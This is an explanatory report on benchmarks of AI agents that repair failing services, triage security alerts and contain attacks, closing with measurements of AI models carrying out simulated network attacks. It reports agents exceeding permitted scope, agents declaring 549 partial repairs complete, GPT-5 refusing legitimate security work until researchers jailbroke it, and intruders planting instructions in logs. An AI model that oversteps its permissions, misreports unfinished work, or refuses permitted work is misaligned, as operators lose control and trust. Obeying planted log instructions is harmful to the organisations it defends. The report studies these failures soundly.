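### When the diagnosis is right and the repair is wrong

A right diagnosis improves the odds of a repair without guaranteeing it. If $D$ stands for a right diagnosis and $M$ for a successful repair, Claude Code's result without noise breaks down as

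$$P(D \text{ and } M) = P(D) \times P(M \mid D) = 0.726 \times 0.836 \approx 0.607$$

About one in six correct diagnoses did not lead to a successful repair. Claude Code repaired 75.6% of the failures overall, and in about 15% of its runs it repaired a failure that it had first misdiagnosed. Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 did so in about 24% of its runs. Sometimes the agent had applied the usual remedy for a familiar symptom, and sometimes it had noticed that the failure persisted and tried another idea. A manager who approved those repairs based on the first diagnosis would have relied on a wrong explanation.

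Qi, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?*, studied the gap between diagnosis and repair. They created 302 incidents in the same 11-part shop and gave the evidence to models from five families: Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax, DeepSeek and GLM. With a retrieval system supplying relevant material, the models named the right program in 91.4% to 99.7% of incidents but chose a valid repair in only 36.8% to 60.3%. Even when a model correctly identified both the program and the type of fault, its repair was invalid in 39.5% to 62.0% of cases.

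A typical example involves DNS, the system that turns names into network addresses. Suppose the shopping-cart program can't look up the address of another program it needs. The remedy is to repair the lookup. Restarting the program, a common response to any kind of trouble, wouldn't help because it would still use the same broken lookup.

Qi and colleagues also gave the correct diagnosis to a fixed rule that applies one set remedy to each type of fault. The rule chose a valid repair 59.9% of the time, about as often as the best model did after diagnosing correctly. Knowing the program and the type of fault isn't enough to choose the repair, because many repairs also need a detail such as which route to restore or how much memory to allow. The models could look for such details in the logs and settings, but gained almost nothing from having them.

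These figures may exaggerate the problem. Qi and colleagues counted a repair as valid only if it matched a list they had drawn up for the incident. All 146 of the Qwen model's repairs that passed this check also worked when tested on the live shop, so the check rarely accepts a bad repair. It is less clear whether it rejects some good ones. Qi and colleagues also created the faults with Chaos Mesh, a tool that produces symptoms such as failed requests on demand. Clark and colleagues object to tests built this way because the only real fix is to switch the tool off.

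The difficulty seems to extend beyond microservices. Chen, Zeng and colleagues, who built an agent for Huawei's cloud data warehouse, argue that earlier database assistants can read manuals and past tickets but don't learn how an intervention changes the system.

### Repairs that have to last

Whether an agent passes also depends on what counts as a repair. Clark and colleagues point out that a script that just keeps restarting programs can "solve" 8 of the 18 repair problems in ITBench, an older test, because restarting clears the alert even though the underlying fault remains.

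Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026), in *Incident-Arena*, designed a stricter test. They used two real open-source products, a business management system and an online shop, along with a workplace chat service they built themselves. They wrote 20 tasks and gave each agent an hour, read-only access to logs and measurements, and permission to change only certain things. An attempt passes if it clears two gates, whose checks the agent can't see.

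The outcome gate tests whether the service works. For three minutes after the agent finishes, new traffic runs through the system while the test software records how many requests succeed and how quickly. The safety gate tests whether the repair is sound. The test software restarts the affected program or triggers the fault again, then checks that the repair is still in place, that protected data is intact and that the agent stayed within its permitted scope. An agent that empties a clogged queue by deleting customers' messages might pass the outcome gate but would fail the safety gate.

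Fu and colleagues ran ten models at every available level of reasoning effort, which controls how much a model works through a problem before acting. Each model attempted each task three times at each level, for 3,000 attempts in total. The results below are for six of the models, averaged over the effort levels.

| Model | Pass rate | Estimated chance of passing the same task three times in a row |
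| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.0% | 41.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.0% | 34.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44.0% | 24.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 39.3% | 17.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 30.7% | 9.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 26.3% | 9.5% |

The best single configuration was GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, at its second-highest effort level. Fu and colleagues give its pass rate as 64.3%, 65% and 60.0% in different places. Their totals for passes and failures are also slightly inconsistent, so small differences between models mean little. The uncertainty range for GPT-6 Astra's average is 43% to 74%.

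The last column is more useful to an operator. If GPT-6 Astra had the same 59% chance of passing each task, it would pass three times in a row only about 21% of the time. The estimate is twice as high because the model is reliable on some tasks and nearly always fails others. An operator who knew which incidents belonged to which group could hand over those the model handles reliably and keep the rest.

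### Knowing when to stop

Agents in Incident-Arena often failed even after making the correct changes. They made their first correct change at a median of 3.3 minutes into the hour. In 1,638 attempts the agent made every change in the reference solution, but only 966 of those attempts (59%) passed.

About half of the other 672 failed only the outcome gate. The agent had made the right changes but declared the job done before the service had recovered. Sometimes a queue was still draining or a program was still restarting. More often, the fault had left damage that the changes didn't undo, such as duplicated records or a backlog of messages. For example, a shop's payment program might fail for twenty minutes before an agent repairs it. New payments then go through, but thousands of old ones are still waiting and slow everything down until somebody clears them.

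Nearly all the rest failed the safety gate. In 145 attempts, the agent moved a database's scheduled maintenance to another unsafe time. In 38, it corrected the number of database connections a program could hold but later raised it above the permitted limit. Changes outside the permitted scope, which were common throughout the test, also caused failures here.

Agents that made no further changes after completing a repair passed 70% of the time, compared with 53% for those that did. Agents that declared the job done within two minutes of their last correct change passed 72% of the time, while those that took ten minutes or more passed 19%. Fu and colleagues conclude that agents should check the service under load and leave a good repair alone. This advice is sensible, but the figures don't prove that working longer causes failure. An agent whose measurements still look bad has a reason to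 keep working, so the slow attempts probably include many that were already going badly.

Agents were also poor at noticing that they had done only part of a job. Twelve of the tasks contained more than one fault. In 595 attempts at those tasks, agents made some but not all of the necessary changes. They declared 549 of these attempts complete, but only 15 of the 595 passed.

More reasoning effort didn't help much. For the eight models that offered the same five levels, the average pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest level to 43.8% at the highest, while the average cost of an attempt rose from $1.46 to $3.38. The uncertainty range for the 4.6-point gain includes zero. An agent can reason at length about the cause of a fault, then stop once the alarm clears without checking for a backlog. Such an agent would probably benefit more from a rule requiring it to watch the service for several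 minutes and look for remaining damage before closing the incident.

### Sixty faults in an hour

In both SREGym and Incident-Arena, the agent is given a problem and submits an answer. An engineer on duty has to work out how many problems there are, and new ones arrive before the old ones are finished. Tian and colleagues built SRE-Marathon to test agents under these conditions. They injected about sixty faults into a running service over an hour, slightly more than the number of tickets CENIC's engineers opened in an average day. The faults came four times as fast at the end of the hour as at the start, and the agent could continue working for another half hour afterward. On average, about six faults were active at once.

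One fault may set off several alerts, so the agent can't treat each alert as a separate problem. It also can't always tell which fault caused an alert, because 39% to 76% of alerts, depending on the service, were consistent with more than one active fault. Many of the faults came from new code that had passed its automated tests, so the agent sometimes had to find a defect in the source code or roll the service back to an earlier version.

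The score gives credit for three stages. Number the injected faults from 1 to $n$. For fault $i$, let $g_i = 1$ if the agent grouped its alerts correctly, $l_i = 1$ if it located the exact program and change responsible, and $r_i = 1$ if it repaired the fault while the fault was still active. Each is 0 otherwise. If the agent attempted a forbidden action at any time, $d = 1$. Then

$$\text{score} = \frac{100}{3n} \left(1 - \frac{d}{2}\right) \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i \left(1 + l_i (1 + r_i)\right)$$

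Because of the multiplication, a later stage earns credit only if the agent also completed the earlier ones. In a run with four faults, for example, suppose the agent completes all three stages for one fault, groups the alerts for another but identifies the wrong change as the cause, and misses the other two. It earns $1 + \frac{1}{3}$ out of a possible 4, or 33.3 points. One attempt to read a protected password would halve that to 16.7.

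An agent could also score 33.3 by grouping every fault's alerts correctly and doing nothing else, or 66.7 by diagnosing every fault but repairing none, so the best score, 41.3, is not a repair rate. The table compares some of the ten methods by their average scores across the three services.

| Method and model | Grouped | Located | Repaired in time | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep-agent, Kimi K2.5 | 77.5% | 49.1% | 1.7% | 41.3 |
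| Runbook, no language model | 65.8% | 36.4% | 2.4% | 33.5 |
| Keep-agent, GPT-5.6 Luna | 65.6% | 31.3% | 1.7% | 31.3 |
| ReAct, Kimi K2.5 | 69.4% | 7.9% | 0.6% | 25.4 |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.2% | 13.8% | 2.3% | 20.4 |
| Claude Code, GPT-5.6 Luna | 40.7% | 7.0% | 0.0% | 14.3 |

No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults in time. The runbook had the highest repair rate. It is a fixed table that matches each alert to one action: roll back after errors or delays, add copies when a program is unavailable, and restart in most other cases. Only Keep-agent completed all three stages for any fault, which it did three times in six runs.

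Keep-agent and the runbook both group alerts by fixed rules. ReAct, a simple agent that alternates between reasoning and using tools, grouped alerts almost as well but rarely identified the cause. As the number of faults grew, it wrote many more reports but didn't take many more actions. When it acted, it usually chose a program that was faulty but applied the wrong remedy. Of its 46 actions, 44 targeted faults that it never repaired, much like the mistakes that Qi and colleagues found.

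Tian and colleagues also measured how much customers suffered, compared with a run in which nobody intervened. The runbook did 11% worse than doing nothing, but this result is unreliable. One agent, using Kimi K2.5, never changed anything yet did 7% better than the run without intervention, and another did 24% worse after only five actions in three runs. Each comparison relied on a single recording without intervention, so chance could account for differences of this size.

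### How far the low repair rate can be trusted

The 2.4% repair rate depends heavily on the test conditions. Each fault lasted only four to twelve minutes before the test software removed it. With Kimi K2.5, the methods that grouped alerts well typically took two and a half to just over three minutes to report a fault, so a four-minute fault could disappear before the agent's next turn. Repairing source code also meant building and installing a new version, which can take several minutes. Real faults don't usually disappear on a schedule, so an agent that needs twenty minutes might still be useful.

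Tian and colleagues deliberately set a heavier load than a normal hour would bring. They kept the cost of models below $8 per run and limited the agent to 110 seconds of work in each two-minute cycle. They chose two inexpensive models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, because real teams process large numbers of alerts. Flagship models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 might do considerably better.

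Lighter runs support some of these doubts. When Tian and colleagues injected only five faults and left them active until the end of the run, ReAct repaired half of them. With ten faults, it repaired 18%. The full runs differed in several ways, including the load and the time available, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed. But even with five faults and plenty of time, ReAct grouped, located and repaired only about 17%.

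The scores also depend partly on chance. ReAct scored 20.1 in one full run on an online shop and 7.3 in another run on the same shop with a different sequence of faults, so another set of runs could easily change the order of the middle rows in the table. The low repair rate is a more reliable finding, because it appeared with both models and in every sequence of faults.

Together, the tests suggest that performance falls as the work becomes more realistic, but their percentages aren't directly comparable. Incident-Arena used stronger models than SREGym and still produced similar or lower pass rates, which suggests that its tasks were harder or its grading stricter. SRE-Marathon used weaker models, which explains some of its drop.

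### Comparison with human administrators

Low scores might mean only that the tests are unreasonably hard. Fu and colleagues ran a script that applies the right repair to each Incident-Arena task, and showed that every task can be solved. But the repairs were written into the script, so its success reveals little about how well an engineer would do in an hour.

*DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on database faults and was designed to close four gaps between earlier tests and real operations. The agents work on a running database, search through thousands of measurements, choose between remedies with different drawbacks, and face faults that spread from one part of the database to another. According to Fu and colleagues, human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the 106 scenarios (99), while the best automated method safely repaired 17.9% (19).

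This is strong evidence that the scenarios were feasible and that, in mid-2026, skilled people did much better than the automated methods tested. It doesn't show how large the gap is for the newest models, because DBA-Bench appeared in July 2026, before GPT-6 Astra. The benchmark also covers only PostgreSQL, a widely used database. *DiagDBench* (2026), a newer test with 454 expert-annotated faults in two database systems, also found persistent weaknesses in several database agents.

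### Commercial agents

Companies can already buy agents for this work, including Amazon's AWS DevOps Agent and Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent. SREGym, Incident-Arena and SRE-Marathon tested neither product, so their results are only indirect evidence of how well these agents work. The monitoring company Datadog used SREGym when launching a model called Scout 1.0, as did the makers of Devin Oncall, an agent that responds to an alarm first and calls a person when needed. Good scores on a public test are encouraging, but a supplier can tune its product to that test, and a customer's systems will have different faults.

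A product's language model is also a poor predictor of how well the product will perform. In SRE-Marathon, Kimi K2.5 scored from 3.7 to 41.3 depending on the software around it. The best of those systems used about a tenth as many tokens (the units of text that suppliers charge for) as the worst. It grouped alerts mostly by fixed rules and called the model once every two minutes, after gathering the evidence.

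## Sorting and investigating security alerts

An agent that repairs an online shop can check its work by seeing whether orders go through again. Closing a security alert gives no such feedback. A careful intruder may do nothing visible for months, so a real attack can look the same as a false alarm after the alert is closed, and people may never look at the alert again. An organisation deciding whether to let agents close alerts therefore needs to know how many alerts about real attacks they would close by mistake, which is hard to measure.

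### How an alert arises and what an analyst checks

Most alerts come from detection rules, which fire when logs match a specified pattern of activity. *Carbon Filter* (Oliver, 2024) describes products that use such rules to monitor laptops and servers, and whose customers may face tens of millions of alerts a day. When a rule keeps firing on something harmless, security staff often add an exception to it. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that these exceptions accumulate and persist in collections of detection rules. An intruder whose activity matches an old exception raises no alert.

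*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a mail server, where one rule raises an alert for every successful login, with a severity of 3 out of 15. In this case, one employee's account had logged in seven times in three minutes.

To investigate an account that logged in from two continents, a first-tier analyst would look up the account and check the login address against threat intelligence, such as lists of addresses that attackers have used. The analyst would also check whether the logins came from the employee's usual machine and what the account did next. Failed attempts just beforehand would suggest somebody was guessing the password. Each check may need a search in a different system, and each answer affects what to look for next.

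An agent makes the same checks with tools. In *CORTEX*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025) gave their agents tools that retrieve a user's record, describe a machine and search the logs. The agent reads each result, chooses the next search, then closes or escalates the alert and gives its reasons. In the mail server case, the logs showed no failed logins and no logins from outside the company's network. A mail program that keeps reconnecting produces this pattern, so the system correctly closed the alert.

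Software could already close alerts before language models were available. *A Graph-Based Approach to Alert Contextualisation in Security Operations Centres* (2025) describes AACT, a machine-learning system that imitates analysts' past decisions and automatically dismisses clearly harmless alerts. AACT depends on a history of similar decisions, whereas an agent can look for new evidence about an alert unlike any in that history.

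### The base-rate problem

Suppose a security operations centre (SOC) receives 1,000 alerts a day, of which 10 are real. A system catches 95% of the real ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. (All of these numbers are invented.) Each day it escalates

$$10 \times 0.95 + 990 \times 0.05 = 9.5 + 49.5 = 59$$

alerts, and only $9.5 / 59 \approx 16\%$ of them are real. It also closes half a real alert a day on average, or about 180 a year.

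Harmless alerts outnumber real ones by 99 to 1, so five out of six escalations are false alarms even though the system classifies 95% of each kind correctly. Stefan Axelsson described this problem for intrusion detection in 2000.

A single accuracy figure does not show how many real alerts a system misses or how many false alarms it raises. The system in the example classifies 95% of alerts correctly, but a program that closed every alert without reading it would classify 99% correctly and miss every attack. The share of closed alerts that are harmless also makes the system look better than it is. That share is 940.5 out of 941, or 99.95%, yet the system still misses 180 real alerts a year. To decide whether a system may close alerts without review, an organisation needs its catch rate, its false-alarm rate, the number of real alerts to expect, and an estimate of the harm a missed one would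 cause.

The 180 missed alerts could mean fewer than 180 successful attacks. One attack often sets off several alerts, and catching any of them may be enough, though a quiet attack may set off only one.

*A Graph-Based Approach* cites a study in which SOCs ignored 62% of all alerts. If they picked those alerts at random, they would miss about six of the ten real ones every day, or more than 2,200 a year. Teams try to ignore the least important alerts, so the true number should be lower. But an agent that misses 180 a year may still be a big improvement, which is a good argument for letting agents close some alerts.

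### Searching a live log system

Tsegai and colleagues built ALERT-BENCH to test whether agents given a single alert can find the rest of the evidence themselves. They replayed four days of recorded logs through a working security information and event management system (SIEM). The sample contains 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from an attack.

They first tested five common ways of organising an agent, all using GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. The simplest, which made a few searches and gave an answer, did best but still missed 40.4% of the attack alerts. The most elaborate ones cost up to almost seven times as much and missed more. One of these, which ran three separate investigations and took a majority vote, missed 54.2%.

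Judging by the investigation records, this was partly because the agents often treated an empty search as evidence that nothing was wrong. ReAct, the simple agent that also appeared in SRE-Marathon, dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something. But a search can also return nothing because the agent searched the wrong machine or the wrong hour.

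Agents became less accurate when asked to review their own verdicts. One approach corrected 16 wrong verdicts but changed 79 right ones to wrong, while another corrected 25 and changed 132 to wrong. The agents also searched about as much before closing an alert as before escalating it, even though an analyst sees escalated alerts and can correct mistakes in them.

Tsegai and colleagues then designed AIDA, which uses three agents. The first plans the searches, which an ordinary program runs, and proposes a verdict. The second sees the evidence but not the first agent's reasoning, and challenges the verdict. The third makes the final decision, and needs stronger evidence to close an alert than agents in the earlier approaches did. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and wrongly escalated 12 of the 1,022 harmless ones. Each alert took about 13 seconds and cost about 11 cents.

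When AIDA handled the seven mailbox logins, its first agent was 95% confident that they were an attack, the second pointed out that nothing in the logs supported this, and the third closed the alert. The third agent overruled the first on 31 alerts in total, correctly each time. But all 31 were false alarms, so the debate between agents never led AIDA to catch an attack that the first agent had dismissed.

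In a smaller test on 300 alerts, the first agent alone caught 92.6% of the attack alerts, the same share as the full system. Most of AIDA's improvement in catching attacks therefore seems to come from how the first agent gathers evidence, including its instruction to treat a search that returns nothing as missing evidence. Tsegai and colleagues also adjusted the agents' instructions using 170 other alerts from the same recording, which may have helped.

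A more serious weakness of ALERT-BENCH is that it mostly measures whether an agent recognises noisy scanning of a website. Two rules about web server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A filter that escalated alerts from those two rules and closed everything else would have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, beating AIDA. However, nobody could have known in advance to pick those two rules, and on a real website broken links would set off the same kind of rule.

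AIDA missed one of the two alerts about an intruder gaining administrator rights, which is far more serious than scanning, but two alerts are too few to draw a conclusion. In a second recording with more varied attacks, AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and wrongly escalated two of the 317 harmless ones.

### Specialised agents on real investigations

In CORTEX, a routing agent sends each alert to one or more specialist agents based on the alert's type. One specialist checks for logins more than 500 miles apart with too little time to travel between them. A final agent combines the findings and escalates the alert if any specialist flags it as needing action.

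Wei and colleagues tested CORTEX on investigations recorded in working security operations centers, which makes their data more realistic than most. CORTEX had an F1 score of 0.78 for alerts that needed action, compared with 0.66 for a single agent with the same tools. But it took 152 seconds per alert instead of 45 and used almost six times as many tokens.

If $P$ is the share of escalated alerts that are real and $R$ the share of real alerts that the system catches, then

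$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

With an F1 score of 0.78, recall (the share of real alerts caught) could be anywhere from 0.64 to 1, so CORTEX might have missed no real alerts or more than a third of them. Wei and colleagues list recall among their measures but don't report it in their results.

They also report that the false-positive rate fell from 24.9% to 14.2%. But they say they calculated this rate from alerts the system judged not to need action, which makes the figures hard to interpret because a false positive is normally an alert wrongly judged to need action. Four of the seven authors work for Fluency Security, a security vendor.

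### Training exercises and repeated runs

Agents do much better when they are given the evidence. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 135 alerts, each with a recording of the network traffic behind it. GPT-5 judged 98% of the 100 alerts in the first set correctly, and 97.1% of the 35 in the second.

The second set shows the base-rate problem in real results. Only five of its alerts were real attacks, and every model caught four of them. GPT-4o-mini, the weakest model, classified just 51.4% of the alerts correctly, but the accuracy gap between it and GPT-5 came entirely from harmless alerts. Five attacks are also too few to measure either model's catch rate well. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 38% to 96%.

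Jajodia and colleagues also tested 11 models on 25 longer investigations, taken from websites that train junior analysts. Each investigation has a series of questions, such as which address scanned the network and which file the victim downloaded. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best. It answered an average of 81.7% of the questions per investigation correctly, but got every question right in only 8 of the 25. One failure often caused others. For example, an agent that couldn't extract a malicious file from the recorded traffic couldn't answer any questions about that file.

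GPT-5 refused some of this work as a policy violation until the researchers used a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its restrictions. A SOC can hardly rely on jailbreaks, so it would need to arrange access that permits this work with the supplier. Both leading models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher.

Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, studied whether a model reaches the same verdict each time it investigates the same alert. They invented one alert, which said only "Suspicious behaviour", and paired it with two half-hour sets of recorded logs, one from an attack and one from a quiet period. Four small models could choose from a list of database queries, write one of their own and search the text logs for keywords. Each model investigated the alert 100 times with each set of logs.

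| Model | Attack: called malicious | Quiet period: called harmless | Quiet period: called uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3 30B | 95% | 85% | 14% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 94% | 89% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81% | 52% | 48% |

When the models saw only the alert and a short summary of the logs, none of them ever called the attack malicious. Searches turned up evidence such as 286 failed logins for a single user. GPT-5-mini never missed the attack, but it also never closed the harmless alert, so it would have saved the analysts no work. These results measure consistency on two cases, so they provide little evidence about how the models would handle other alerts.

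### What these rates would mean in a working day

*SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent built by the researchers' employer, Amazon Web Services (AWS). The researchers re-enacted past incidents in live cloud environments, creating 794 cases from 129 patterns, and let the agent search the resulting logs. It caught 97.1% of the attacks and closed 73.4% of the harmless cases. They estimate from operational data that human second-tier analysts working under time pressure catch 85–90% of attacks and close 70–80% of harmless alerts.

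Attacks made up 60% of the AWS cases and 18% of the alerts in ALERT-BENCH, far higher shares than in most SOCs. The next table applies the measured rates to the hypothetical day with 1,000 alerts, 10 of which are attacks.

| System | Alerts escalated per day | Share of escalated alerts that are real | Real alerts missed per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented example | 59 | 16% | 180 |
| Best of the five common approaches in ALERT-BENCH | 7 | 86% | 1,480 |
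| AIDA | 21 | 45% | 110 |
| AWS's agent | 270 | 4% | 110 |
| Human analysts, on AWS's estimate | 210–310 | 3–4% | 370–550 |

AIDA and the AWS agent miss about the same number of attacks, but the AWS agent leaves people with about 13 times as many alerts to read. The two systems were measured on different alerts, so the table can't show which is better. By AWS's own figures, its agent misses far fewer attacks than people do and raises false alarms at a similar rate. But AWS has an interest in its agent comparing well, and the human analysts didn't work on the same 794 cases.

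### Attacks made to look ordinary

Skilled intruders are harder to notice than someone scanning a website thousands of times, because they log in with stolen passwords and use the same tools as the staff. In *LEGION*, Amouyal, Glick and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 74 attacks that a security expert designed to resemble normal work. They hid the attacks among hundreds of thousands of events in simulated companies, along with harmless activity that looks suspicious, such as an employee on a business trip logging in from an unfamiliar device.

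Every case in LEGION starts with an alert about a real attack, so it tests investigation but not the decision to close an alert. The agents had to list the attacker's traces, such as internet addresses and web domains. They found 82–88% of them, but 28–39% of what they listed was unrelated to the attack. Blocking every address on such a list would also cut off legitimate users. The agents reached 96–97% of the expected conclusions about attacks lasting around an hour, but only 86–91% for campaigns lasting several days.

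Amouyal and colleagues tripled the amount of misleading harmless activity for only one agent, and the correct share of the list fell only slightly, from 69% to 67%. They all work for Legion Security, a security vendor.

*APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found larger gaps in AI investigations. The study reconstructed 56 attacks by persistent, well-resourced intruders from published reports and varied which logs were available. On average, eleven models gathered enough evidence for 44.3% of the attack actions that the logs could reveal, but the records they cited in their reports supported only 25.0%. An analyst checking such a report would be unable to confirm much of what the agent had found, or to learn what it had missed.

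Intruders can also attack the agent itself, for instance by planting instructions in the logs it reads.

### Measuring missed attacks in a working SOC

There seem to be no independent measurements of how many attacks agents miss in working SOCs. *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) provides the closest evidence, using real alerts from a large company. Chen and Long work at Baidu, so the study isn't independent of industry.

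REFINE writes its own triage instructions. It studies 100 past alerts of one type along with the analysts' verdicts, drafts instructions, tests them on the same alerts and revises them. It accepts a version only if that version catches every threat among the 100. If no version does, people continue to handle that type of alert.

Chen and colleagues then tested the accepted instructions on 150 later alerts for each of four types. The instructions caught every threat for three types but only 80.7% for the fourth, so a perfect record on past alerts didn't guarantee a good one later. One test set also contained only five threats, and a system that catches 55% of threats on average would catch all five about one time in 20.

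The study treated the analysts' verdicts as correct, so if an analyst and the agent both dismissed a real attack, that counted as a success. Any measurement that relies on past decisions has this flaw.

Chen and colleagues propose checking a sample of the alerts that the agent closes. This is sensible, but slow at realistic rates. In the invented example, the system closes 941 alerts a day, including an average of one real alert every two days. Rechecking 1% of the closed alerts would find a missed one about every 200 days. A SOC could learn more quickly by staging harmless imitation attacks and counting how many the agent closes, although this tests only the kinds of attack that somebody thought to imitate.

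### The dispute over a SOC without analysts

Some vendors forecast that security operations centers will run without human analysts within a few years. Wei and colleagues note that Radiant Security and Dropzone AI already advertise agents that investigate alerts from start to finish. Both companies earn money when customers give this work to agents, while firms that charge for monitoring by human analysts benefit if people keep doing it.

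The argument for such a SOC is that it could investigate more alerts than people do, and faster. People already leave many alerts unread, while AIDA could investigate 1,000 a day for about $110. The results also come from models more than a year old, so current agents may miss fewer attacks.

One objection is that an agent lacks business context. If an accountant downloads the entire customer database at midnight, that is alarming unless auditors are due in the morning, and the audit may appear only in somebody's diary. Chen and colleagues argue that analysts' knowledge of what matters to a company is hard to put fully into words and keeps changing. Tsegai and colleagues are more optimistic and think agents could get much of the missing context from maintenance schedules and records of approved changes. That would work for companies that keep such records up to date.

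Novel attacks are a harder problem because an agent that triages alerts sees an attack only if it triggers a rule. Senior analysts search for attacks that no rule covers, and none of the triage tests measures whether agents could do this instead. Jajodia and colleagues, from a Canadian university and a defence research agency, think higher-tier work depends too heavily on human judgement to leave much room for full automation. They have no evident product to sell, though Canada's defence department helped fund the study. Tsegai and colleagues recommend human review for high-impact decisions and present AIDA as support for analysts. One of them works at Google, which sells security software, so he has no obvious commercial reason to play down automation.

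The sceptics have the better case for now, because nobody has shown how many disguised or new attacks an agent would miss in a real company. This is a reason to keep analysts, but it doesn't justify having them read every alert. A security operations centre (SOC) could let an agent close alerts about routine mailbox logins, have analysts recheck a sample of them, and send every alert about administrator rights to a person. If the agent closed an alert triggered by a simulated attack, the SOC could return that type of alert to its analysts.

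## Containing an attack and recovering from it

Once an analyst or an agent concludes that an alert is real, somebody has to stop the attack, remove the intruder and repair the damage. Suppose an accounts clerk opens a malicious invoice and an intruder takes control of her laptop. The security team would normally work through seven steps, some of which overlap.

| Step | How soon | Can the team undo it? | What it interrupts |
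| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Isolate the machine | Minutes | Yes, in about a minute | One person's work, or a whole service if the machine is a server |
| Disable the account | Minutes | Yes | Everything a person or program does with that account |
| Block traffic | Minutes | Yes | Legitimate users of the same address or service |
| Preserve evidence | Before anything restarts or wipes the machine | Lost evidence is gone for good | Little, but it delays the repair |
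| Remove the attacker | Days | Partly | Everyone, if all staff have to change their passwords |
| Patch the flaw | Hours | Usually | A restart, and any program that the patch breaks |
| Restore systems and data | Days to months | Not if it overwrites the only copy | Services stay down until it finishes |

### From isolation to recovery

To isolate the laptop, the team uses security software already installed on it to block every connection except the team's own. The team can then examine the laptop remotely and reconnect it later. Switching the laptop off would also stop the intruder, but would erase its working memory, which may hold the only trace of what the intruder ran.

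Isolating the clerk's computer doesn't stop an intruder who has copied her password and is using it from another machine, so the team also disables her account and ends any open sessions. Programs have accounts too, and disabling the one the payroll software uses could leave the whole company unpaid.

Blocking traffic can affect many more people. If the team knows which internet address the intruder is using, one firewall rule is enough. If it doesn't know how far the intruder has got, it may have to shut down whole services. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions took several online services offline "as a precaution" on 27 November 2026 (Martin, *British government takes services offline following 'cyber incident'*, 2026). Some systems were still offline a day later (CBS News, *Cyberattack hits U.K. work and pensions department, some systems still offline*, 2026). The shutdown did less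 harm because regular benefit payments continued and the department promised not to penalise people who missed appointments because of the attack.

The team preserves evidence by copying the laptop's memory and disk and saving logs that would otherwise expire. It needs this evidence to work out how the intruder got in and what data left the network. The answers affect whom the organisation must notify. An automated system that wiped an infected laptop within a minute would get the clerk back to work quickly but would destroy much of this evidence.

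Removing only part of an attacker's access can backfire, because an intruder who loses one of three ways into the network learns that somebody is watching and may hide better or start doing damage. The team therefore tries to find every foothold first and close them all together. Isolating the laptop could also alert the intruder, but it is usually worth the risk when the attack could spread within minutes.

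The team then has to patch the flaw that let the intruder in. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations to fix vulnerabilities "within hours, not days", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The team restores systems last, because an intruder still in the network could damage them again. The backups may be damaged too. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, found that attackers targeted backup systems more precisely in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

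Isolating machines, disabling accounts and blocking addresses are urgent and easy to reverse, so they are the obvious steps to automate. Removing an attacker and restoring data take days of investigation, and some mistakes are permanent.

### How fast attacks spread

The case for automatic containment depends on how much time a person would have. CrowdStrike, an American company whose software protects laptops and servers, measures breakout time, the time between an intruder's first access and the move to a second machine. The average for criminal intrusions was 29 minutes in 2025, which CrowdStrike (2026) calls a 65% increase in speed, implying an average of about 48 minutes in 2024. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds. In another intrusion, the attacker began copying data out within four minutes of getting in, according to SecurityBrief's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns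 CrowdStrike* (2026).

Mandiant measures a different interval, the time between a break-in and the hand-over of access to a second group. Criminals often specialise, so one group breaks in and another may then deploy ransomware. The median time to hand-over was more than eight hours in 2022, according to Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), and 22 seconds in 2025, according to Security Point Break's *M-Trends 2026* (2026). A minor infection, such as one from a malicious advertisement, can therefore become a serious intrusion before anyone has read the first alert, although a hand-over doesn't mean that the attack has spread.

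Both companies sell fast response services, and SANS, a security training organisation, cautions that such statistics reflect each company's own cases. The averages could be off by a good deal, but the practical problem would remain, because a small firm can't respond in 29 or 48 minutes if its only IT administrator is asleep.

### Attacks carried out by AI agents

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how far AI agents can carry an attack without help. Its test range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploration to complete takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take people about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3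 of 10 attempts and completing an average of 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16.

A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the paper about this range, found that each doubling of computing power added roughly the same amount of progress.

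The models started with access to the network. It had no active defenders and few defensive tools, and setting off alerts carried no penalty. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once given access.

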